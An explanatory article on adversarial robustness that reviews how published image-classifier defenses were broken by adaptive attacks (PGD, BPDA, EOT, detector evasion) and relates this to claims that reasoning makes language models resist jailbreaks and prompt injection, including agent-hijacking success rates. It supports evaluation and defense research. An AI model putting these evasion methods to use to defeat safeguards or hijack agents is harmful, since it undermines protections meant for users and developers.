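# Testing whether reasoning makes AI models robust: lessons from broken adversarial example defenses

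## Adversarial attacks, defenses and reasoning models

Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered to make a machine learning model err. The best-known ones are photographs. An attacker can change the colors in a picture of a cat by amounts too small to see and cause an image classifier that recognized the original to label it guacamole. By 2004, researchers had shown that spam filters have a similar weakness. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks, according to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

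Many researchers then proposed defenses, but most that looked strong on publication failed once somebody designed an attack for them. Since January 2025, researchers have similarly hoped that language models, the systems behind chatbots, become harder to attack when they reason longer before answering. Most of the vocabulary for testing this comes from the work on images.

### The small-change rule and the threat model

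Write x for an image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. An altered image x′ counts as an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where D measures the distance between the two images and ε (epsilon) is a limit that the tester sets beforehand. The usual D is the largest change to any single pixel value, known as the ℓ∞ distance, so the rule comes down to this: no pixel may move by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit is 8/255, about 3% of the range. A pixel at 120 may then end up anywhere between 112 and 128.

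The limit stands in for the idea that the change should not alter what the picture shows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that real attackers have no reason to respect it. They defend it because it is exact, and because a classifier that fails under such a tight limit will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. It means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can change, what resources they have and what they want. An attacker who can change the whole image can beat any classifier, so a claim of robustness with no stated limits is either trivially false or impossible to refute. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

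The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights, and black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Some cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's design but not its weights. Carlini and colleagues argue that even a black-box threat model should assume the attacker knows how the defense works. They take this principle from cryptography, where designers publish the algorithm and keep only the key secret.

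### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference point for the field. It runs the machinery of training in reverse. Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that says how wrong a network with weights θ is about image x with label y, and adjusts the weights to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up:

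1. Start from a random image x₀ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, its sign shows whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, clip it back to the limit.
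5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check the label.

In one line, with Π for the clipping in step 4 and ∇L for the gradient in step 2:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The rule keeps only the sign of the gradient because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Each pixel can change by the full limit regardless of the others, so the loss rises most steeply when all of them move by the same amount. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε.

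PGD needs white-box access because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. A black-box attacker can instead estimate the gradient from many queries, or run PGD on a different model and send the result to the target. The second method works surprisingly often because adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks.

### Adversarial training

The same attack can serve as a defense. Mądry and colleagues write the goal of a robust classifier as a min-max problem:

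minimize over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

E stands for the average over images and their labels, and δ for the change to the image. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of training images, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels.

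For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes, they trained with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered test images to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training, and small networks sometimes learned nothing useful. NIST nevertheless names it as one of three classes of defense that have proved resilient, along with randomized smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the most likely answer) and formal verification.

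Adversarial training also needs somebody to write down the set of allowed changes before training starts. For pixels that takes one line.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

True robust accuracy is the share of images for which no allowed change fools the classifier. To measure it exactly, a tester would have to check every allowed change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and with ε = 8 each can take up to 17 levels, so the number of candidate images has about 3,780 digits. The tester instead runs an attack, which tries only a handful of them.

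Finding an adversarial example for an image proves that the network can be fooled on that image, but an attack may miss an example that exists. Robust accuracy measured with any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, this bound falls as the attack on the same network gets stronger.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
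| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The last row does not show that the decline ends there, but other evidence suggests that it nearly does. The researchers restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist.

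Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. This is hard to show by experiment because robust accuracy can be high either when the defense is good or when the attack is bad. Some defenses have obfuscated gradients, meaning that they give gradient-based attacks such as PGD no useful direction. PGD then fails to find adversarial examples and the measured robust accuracy is high, even though the weaknesses remain. Most of the defenses they examined had this problem.

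Testing on random inputs is not enough, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while an attacker needs to find only that one case. Mathematical proofs guarantee a minimum robust accuracy, but they usually cover only the specific images someone has checked. In 2019, the levels they could guarantee were often far below what the best unproven defenses appeared to reach.

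Without a proof, the credibility of a robustness claim depends on how hard someone tried to break the defense. A static attack is a fixed set of inputs made without regard to the defense being tested. Someone designs an adaptive attack after the defense is fixed, with full knowledge of how it works. Running PGD with its default settings is not adaptive, even though PGD computes fresh inputs for each network, because the tester still has to ask why this particular defense might stop PGD and change the attack accordingly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no automatic procedure can do this, because each defense needs its own tuning. An adaptive attack doesn't have to be white-box, since an attacker who understands a defense but can only send queries can still design an attack around it.

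### Language models and the claim about reasoning

A language model takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Two kinds of attack matter here, and they differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to break its rules, for example by producing material that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task, and the user is often the victim. Prompt injection is possible because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, without a separate channel for each. It is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use software tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or moving files.

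Most of this work reports attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. The term can mean either the share of attack *attempts* that meet the attacker's goal or the share of attacked *tasks* on which the attacker succeeds at least once, and the two are easy to confuse. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one try and work on the next. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker succeeds at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1% chance of success per try becomes 22% over 25 tries and 63% over 100.

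Real tasks are less uniform than that. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested prompt injections with five malicious goals against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% after 25. If every case had carried the same independent 57% risk per try, 25 tries would have broken practically all of them, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Every model can also be vulnerable even if few attempts succeed. Dziemian (2026) reported that "no model was immune" in a public prompt injection contest with more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models.

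The same CAISI tests show how much results for language models depend on whether the attacks are static or adaptive. The strongest attack already in the test suite hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. A team then wrote new attacks for this particular model, developing them on some of the user tasks and testing them on others, and the best one succeeded in 81% of cases. The model is long out of date, but both rates were measured on it.

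A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the reasoning chain, before its answer. Developers often hide this chain from users. Inference-time compute is the computation used to answer one query, here mostly the length of the chain. The claim under test is that **a reasoning model becomes harder to attack when it uses more inference-time compute.** Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, reported this effect in OpenAI's early reasoning models, with exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found it in smaller open models too, but found that it reverses when attackers can access the reasoning chain.

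Part of the appeal of longer reasoning is that it would avoid a limitation of adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance every way to rephrase or disguise a forbidden request, so developers can train only against the attacks they already know. Extra reasoning doesn't require such a list, and it also tends to improve a model's ordinary answers, whereas adversarial training usually makes them worse.

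### What changes between images and text

The first difference is that text is discrete. A pixel can go from 120 to 121, and the gradient predicts how this will change the loss. Words have no such intermediate values, so the gradient gives at best a hint about which swap might help, and the attacker has to try the candidates. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe the resulting search as close to random, and report that attacks written by hand still beat automated ones at finding the worst inputs. For images, automated attacks were better. An upper bound on robustness from an automated attack on a language model is therefore likely to be looser than one from PGD on an image classifier, and a failed attack is even weaker evidence of robustness than it is for images.

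Text attacks also have no natural ε. Image researchers needed this limit on changes to the input because the correct label depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A rule against a harmful output applies whatever the input, so any text of any length can serve as a jailbreak. Without ε, researchers lack the common measure they used to compare image defenses, and adversarial training has no defined set of inputs over which to maximize the loss. A threat model can still impose other limits, such as which part of the input the attacker writes, how long it may be and how many tries are allowed. Prompt injection already has such a limit, since the attacker controls the web page but not the user's request.

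A program can check which label a classifier picks from a fixed list, but a language model writes free text, and whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of opinion. Many researchers use a second language model as the judge, and Rando and colleagues describe several ways this goes wrong. The judge may count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even a useless one. An input that fools the model may also fool the judge. A defense that filters its outputs with the same judge will get a perfect score by construction. Some attack goals avoid the problem because success is clear-cut, such as getting an agent to send a file to the attacker's address.

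Some argue that jailbreaks are a conceptually simpler problem than adversarial examples for classifiers, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier must assign every label correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the forbidden outputs are hard to define, since the same knowledge can come out in many forms, including as answers to a series of innocent-looking questions. They also address the view that newer models are clearly getting harder to attack, citing the OpenAI study as an example of the evidence for it. They accept that this may be true for the average attack, but they think the field has made little progress on worst-case robustness, for which a weak attack gives only an upper bound.

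## How published image defenses were broken

Most of the evidence that image defenses fail under adaptive attack comes from three studies, published in 2017, 2018 and 2020. They re-tested 32 defenses and broke 30 of them at least partly. The reported results held up for the other two, which were both forms of adversarial training.

### Ten detectors, 2017

In early 2017 nobody had a reliable way to classify adversarial examples correctly, so some researchers tried to detect them instead. A detector only has to flag an altered image so the system can refuse to label it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows the method but doesn't have the trained detector, and one who knows everything about the detector.

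PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, using gradient descent to solve

minimize over x′: ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

ℓ(x′) = max( [largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared distance between the two images. Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score, or logit, for class i, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The loss ℓ falls as the logit for class t rises relative to the others, and stops falling once t leads by a margin κ. The constant c sets the weight given to fooling the network relative to keeping the change small, and a binary search finds a value that works. But if ℓ varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no value of c works well.

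Six of the ten detectors did much worse than reported even when the attacker did not know about them, because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests. One detector, a small network that takes the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of ordinary images as adversarial.

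An attacker who knows about the detector can fold it into the target. Suppose the detector outputs a number D(x) that is positive when it flags an image. Carlini and Wagner added "adversarial" to the N real classes as an extra one, with the score

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · [largest Z(x)ᵢ]

The extra class then has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the image, so an ordinary attack that targets a real class in the combined network finds images that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag. One detector had caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when the attacker ignored it. The combined attack evaded it every time, and the average distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

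Some detectors relied on an apparent natural property of adversarial examples. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Adversarial examples had unusual weights on the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and found that it happened because the attack had changed pixels near the edges of the images, which are almost always zero in ordinary digits. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the weights showed no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

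The best of the ten detectors used dropout, which switches off random neurons. It ran the network 30 times on each image and flagged the image if the predictions varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the extra-class trick, but the detector still caught 60% of their images. The detector measured variation in the network's output probabilities, whose size can change by orders of magnitude, so the search had no good value of c. They then removed the extra class and added up the ordinary loss over several copies of the network, each with a fixed set of neurons switched off. An image that fools all the copies will probably get the same wrong label whichever neurons are switched off. This version succeeded 98% of the time, though Carlini and Wagner knew no more than before.

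Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detection methods that was "not completely broken." On CIFAR-10, attackers had to make changes about five times as large to get past it, but people still could not see them.

### Seven defenses with obfuscated gradients, 2018

ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, accepted 13 papers on defenses. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof and found that seven had obfuscated gradients. They report breaking six of these seven completely and one partly, within the threat models used in the original papers.

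| Method (dataset) | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (CIFAR-10) | Flags images by their distances to neighboring images | Shattered | 5% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
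| Stochastic activation pruning (CIFAR-10) | Switches off random neurons | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Moves the image toward more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Swaps the image for a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
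| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Trains on PGD examples | None | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Adds examples made on an earlier network | None | 15% |

The rows are not a ranking, because their datasets and attack limits differ. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is much harder to classify than CIFAR-10, and MNIST is much easier. Six of the rows limit the change to each pixel to about 8/255. Cascade adversarial training has half that limit, and input transformations and Defense-GAN use a different measure of distance. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense, though its designers argued that it was hard to evade.

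The 47% accuracy for adversarial training is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had measured. Athalye and colleagues also could not push cascade adversarial training far below its reported accuracy, but that was only 16%, while ordinary adversarial training kept more than 70% at the same limit.

#### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when it does not exist or is wrong, usually because the defense contains a step whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. In ten-level thermometer encoding, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly higher or lower value gives the same digits, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is zero.

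The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. To compute a gradient, software first runs the input forward through the network and then works backward from the output. BPDA keeps the real defense on the forward pass and puts a smooth stand-in for the awkward step on the backward pass. Many defenses have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans up the image and f classifies it. Since g is supposed to change an ordinary image very little, g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

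∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

A toy classifier with one input x shows the effect. It rounds x to one decimal and labels it positive if 2·round(x) − 1 is greater than 0. In this example, x starts at 0.62 and the attacker can change it by at most 0.1. The initial score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the label is positive.

1. Rounding turns every value between 0.55 and 0.65 into 0.6, so a tiny change in x leaves the score at 0.2. The true gradient is zero, and a gradient-based attack that starts at 0.62 stays there. The tester concludes that the classifier is robust.
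2. The attacker now keeps the rounding when computing the score but ignores it when computing the gradient. The gradient becomes 2, which means that lowering x should lower the score.
3. The attack moves x down to 0.52, as far as the limit allows. The real classifier rounds this to 0.5, and the score, 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, no longer exceeds 0. The label flips.

A random guess might also have worked here, because 15% of the allowed range lies below 0.55. Guessing is unlikely to work on an image, where thousands of values have to move in the right directions together.

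The stand-in gradient is approximate, so BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack. Keeping the real defense on the forward pass also matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

Thermometer encoding was reported to have 50% accuracy by itself and 80% when combined with adversarial training. BPDA reduced these figures to 0% and 30%, so the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone. Its designers had trained it against their own attack, which could not reliably find adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist stronger attacks.

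#### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses transform the image at random before classifying it, or randomize the network itself. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to attack the average. If t is a random transformation, then

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇f(t(x)) ]

so the attacker can draw several transformations at each step, compute a gradient for each one and follow their mean. Ten draws per step were enough to give useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning.

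The designers of random resizing and padding had tested it against a similar attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and accuracy fell no lower than 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. EOT samples fresh patterns at every step instead of going through them all, and it brought accuracy to 0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

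#### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defenses process the image in a long loop, feeding each result into the next round. The gradient through such a loop is a product with one factor for each round, so it can become too small or too large for an attacker to use. Over 50 rounds, a factor of 0.5 per round shrinks the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵, while a factor of 1.5 increases it to more than 600 million.

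Reparameterization lets an attacker avoid computing gradients through a defense's search loop. Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic image G(z). For each input, the defense runs a long search for the z whose image is closest to the input, then classifies that image instead. The attacker can search over z directly for a generated image that is close to the original and gets the wrong label. In principle, the defense should leave that image unchanged because the generator already produces it. The attacker's gradient then passes through the generator once instead of through every step of the defense's search.

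This attack succeeded every time against an idealized Defense-GAN with a perfect search. The real search is imperfect and tends to return a different image, which made the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded 45% of the time, which gives the 55% in the table. The defense resisted BPDA in part because it did not work as designed, so the 55% is weak evidence for the idea behind it. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, cutting its accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

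#### A mistake in the attack

The 2018 study also contained an error. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that Carlini's re-implementation of the defense left out the step that averages its outputs over many random runs. When they restored this step, the published attack was no longer effective. Fewer than half of its attempts to produce a chosen wrong label succeeded, even with more than 10,000 gradient steps.

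They then noticed that adversarial examples made on the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time, which suggested that the defense hid a weakness without fixing it. So they used gradients from the undefended network to make adversarial examples and tested them on the defended one, which is a form of BPDA. Accuracy fell to 0.1%. The verdict on the defense was correct, but the test used to reach it was faulty, and the mistake went unnoticed for two years. They found it only because both teams had published their code.

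### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests, 2020

These results changed how researchers tested their defenses. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defense papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether the better tests had produced better defenses, they chose 13 recent ones from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They substantially weakened all 13 using only known techniques, and most were no more robust than a comparable network without the defense.

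The following CIFAR-10 results show how different the mistakes were.

| Defense | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack | Problem with the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Gradients held only over tiny distances |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | The attack stopped too early |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Rounding errors spoiled the gradients |
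| Mixup inference | about 57% | 44% | The attack averaged finished examples instead of gradients |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | The attack did not average over the randomness |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | The attack had the wrong objective |

Ensemble diversity is a defense that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers. Its original evaluation made no conceptual error, but the ten-step attack it used was far too weak. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image brought it to 7%. A different kind of attack fooled the defense on the remaining images. It starts from a heavily altered image that the defense already gets wrong and works back toward the original.

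#### Recurring themes

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. One defense rejected an image if random noise changed its classification, or if turning it into an adversarial example took too many steps. Its designers had tested it with a loss made of four conflicting terms. Tramèr and colleagues replaced this loss with a simpler method. They made an adversarial example that the network classified with high confidence, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the defense flagged none of the images. When a simple attack fails, it is also easier to find out why.

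Another theme is to attack the whole defense where possible, and otherwise to target the part that matters. Mixup inference blends the input with other images before classifying it, but the attack in its original test did not compute gradients through the blending. Including the blending cut accuracy to 44%, about what the network achieves without the defense. A more complicated defense combined three networks and computed four scores for every class. Only one score differed much between classes, and attacking that score alone cut accuracy to below 5%.

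The attack's search method also matters. K-Winners-Take-All deliberately makes a network's output jump at almost every small change to the input, so the gradient describes only a tiny region around the current point. Averaging over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image revealed the overall slope, which was enough to break the defense. If a defense includes adversarial training, the attack used during training has to be strong as well. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and fills them in again, reached 32% accuracy under attack when combined with adversarial training, while the same network reached more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

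The remaining themes concern what the attack tries to maximize.

#### Consistent objectives

An attack maximizes a loss, which is only a proxy for the attacker's real goal of fooling the defense. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, an attack can find its maximum and still fail to fool the defense. This problem is different from obfuscated gradients, which prevent the search from reaching the maximum of a consistent loss.

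Their clearest example is a defense they first expected to survive, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right." *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) trains one detector for each class. The detector hᵢ learns to give high scores to ordinary images of class i and low scores to images of other classes, including altered ones. One version of the defense labels an image with the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold.

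To attack an image of class y, Yin and colleagues maximized

L(x′) = the largest hᵢ(x′) with i ≠ y

which is the highest score from any detector for a wrong class. They had reason to choose it, since it beat two standard losses when they attacked the detectors. But the label depends on which score is *highest*, and this loss ignores the score of the correct class. Suppose a picture of a cat gets scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship, and that the attacker has two possible changes to choose from.

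| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Original objective | Dog's lead over the best rival | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | Cat |
| Change A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7 | −2 | Cat |
| Change B | 3.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | Dog |

Change A has a higher value under the original objective than change B, but it raises every score by the same amount and so doesn't change the label. Change B fools the classifier, but its objective value is only 4. An attack that follows this objective uses up its limited changes on A and fails, so the tester counts the image as robust.

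Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a wrong class t and maximized its lead,

Lₜ(x′) = hₜ(x′) − [largest hᵢ(x′) with i ≠ t]

Change B does better on this measure. Once t was ahead by a small margin, they switched to raising hₜ alone, so that the system would not reject the image. They ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

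In the other version of the defense, a standard classifier picks the label, and only the detector for that label can reject the image. The original attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors, which might not belong to the detector for the label the classifier had picked. Targeting a single wrong class throughout the attack cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

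Tramèr and colleagues think 37% and 11% are close to the true values, though the evidence doesn't prove it. Their reason is that the defense is simple and shows no sign of obfuscated gradients. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

A known technique also fails if it optimizes the wrong objective. One detector compared the logits of an image with those of noisy copies, on the theory that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Its designers tested it with EOT, which suits random defenses, but used the standard PGD loss. That loss pushes the network's confidence abnormally high, which the detector also flagged. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. With this objective, EOT fooled the classifier every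 time and never triggered the detector. As with the edge pixels on MNIST, the detector relied on traits of particular attacks rather than a property of all adversarial examples.

An attack with an inconsistent objective can still break a defense. One of the 13 defenses took a majority vote among three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. This objective is inconsistent with the vote because two networks can outvote a third no matter how confident it is, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. Consistency matters most when an attack fails, because failure with an inconsistent objective is very weak evidence of robustness.

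#### No attack works as a template

Many of the original tests reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues warn against this with an informal "no-free-lunch" rule: for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack, the leading automated test at the time, had been applied to four of the same defenses. It only partly succeeded against two of them, which hand-designed attacks broke completely.

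*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could automate the design of adaptive attacks by having them try to break published defenses without help. One agent broke 75% of defenses written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. An agent using a stronger model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. These figures are from March 2025, which is too old to establish what current models can do.

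### Defenses since 2020

Defenses continued to fail in similar ways after 2020, including some of the nine test-time defenses that researchers re-examined in 2022. Sabre, a defense that cleans up images before classifying them, appeared at a top security conference in 2024. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four successive versions of it, changing one line of code each time.

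The first version had a useful gradient, but its designers tested it with BPDA, which replaced that gradient with a worse one and so hid the defense's weakness. Nobody had checked whether this defense needed BPDA, and removing it from the attack cut accuracy to 0%. The designers then added a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere, and Carlini got around it by restoring BPDA. The third version, much like the toy example, rounded its inputs to eight levels. This made the gradient exactly zero, so PGD made no progress and accuracy on CIFAR-10 appeared to be 90%. Carlini ignored the rounding while searching and put it back for the final check, and accuracy fell to 0%. In the fourth version, following the gradient made the classifier more accurate, so Carlini followed it in the opposite direction and cut accuracy to 4%.

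Another 2024 defense combined predictions from several layers of a network at several noisy resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that its randomness and averaging made the gradients nearly useless to a standard attack. Their adaptive attack cut the defense's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These attackers also had to correct their own work, because a bug in the first version of their report had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit.

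Adversarial training has held up much better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in tests, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of change absent from training.

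## Image defenses that compute more at test time

Test-time defenses run extra computation on every image the classifier receives, whereas adversarial training adds computation during training. This makes test-time defenses the closest precedent for the claim that language models get safer when they think for longer. Part of their appeal was also similar, because a test-time defense can adjust to the particular image and can often protect a classifier that somebody else has already trained.

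### Cleaning the input or adapting the model

Input purification changes the image before the classifier sees it. The defender chooses a score A that should be low for ordinary images and high for adversarial ones, then searches near the input x for an image that lowers it:

x̂ = the x′ that minimizes A(x′), with no pixel more than a set amount away from x

The classifier then labels x̂. The search often uses PGD, as attackers do, but with a different goal. Unlike the attacker, the defender doesn't know the correct label, so A can only be a proxy for whether the classifier will be right. One defense, SOAP, measures how much the classifier's outputs differ between two randomly altered versions of the image. Other purifiers have no explicit score and use an image generator to make the input more typical.

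Model adaptation adjusts the network while it runs, rather than changing the image. Closed-loop control, for example, assumes that an adversarial change grows as it passes through the layers. It adds a correction to each layer's output, using several steps of gradient descent to find corrections that bring the outputs closer to the patterns that ordinary images produce.

### Nine defenses re-tested

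Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defenses of these kinds on CIFAR-10 in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Their attacker had white-box access and knew about the loop, but could not predict its random choices. They also tested each classifier without its defense and measured how much longer it took to label an image with the defense.

| Defense | What the loop does | Cost | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Without the defense |
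|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Solves an equation inside the network | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| ATLD+ | Makes the image look unaltered to a second network | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the predicted label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | Lowers a detector's suspicion of the image | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | Raises the loss for all classes at once | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
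| Closed-loop control | Corrects the output of each layer | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive reversal | Restores similarity between altered versions of the image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SOAP | Makes predictions for two altered versions agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

All rows use the 8/255 limit except closed-loop control, which uses 2/255. Its designers had reported 50%, but Croce and colleagues got the 34.5% in the table when they repeated the original test.

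Five of the nine defenses started from a classifier that was already robust. Four of them made it slightly worse, and the fifth did not improve it. ADP has the largest gain, from 0% to 33.7%, but the classifier in the HD row reaches 63.0% with adversarial training alone. The nine designs differ too much to measure how the benefit varies with compute, but those that use more compute show no clear advantage over those that use less.

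SOAP, which uses the most compute, runs five steps of gradient descent under each of 11 limits on the size of the correction and keeps the result with the lowest score. Its designers made adversarial examples for the undefended classifier with the one-step fast gradient sign method, then tested them on the defended one. This often worked better than PGD, which should have been a warning, because an attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. Croce and colleagues attacked the defense directly, averaging the gradients at all the intermediate images in the cleaning process to push the whole sequence toward a wrong label. After 1,000 steps, this attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

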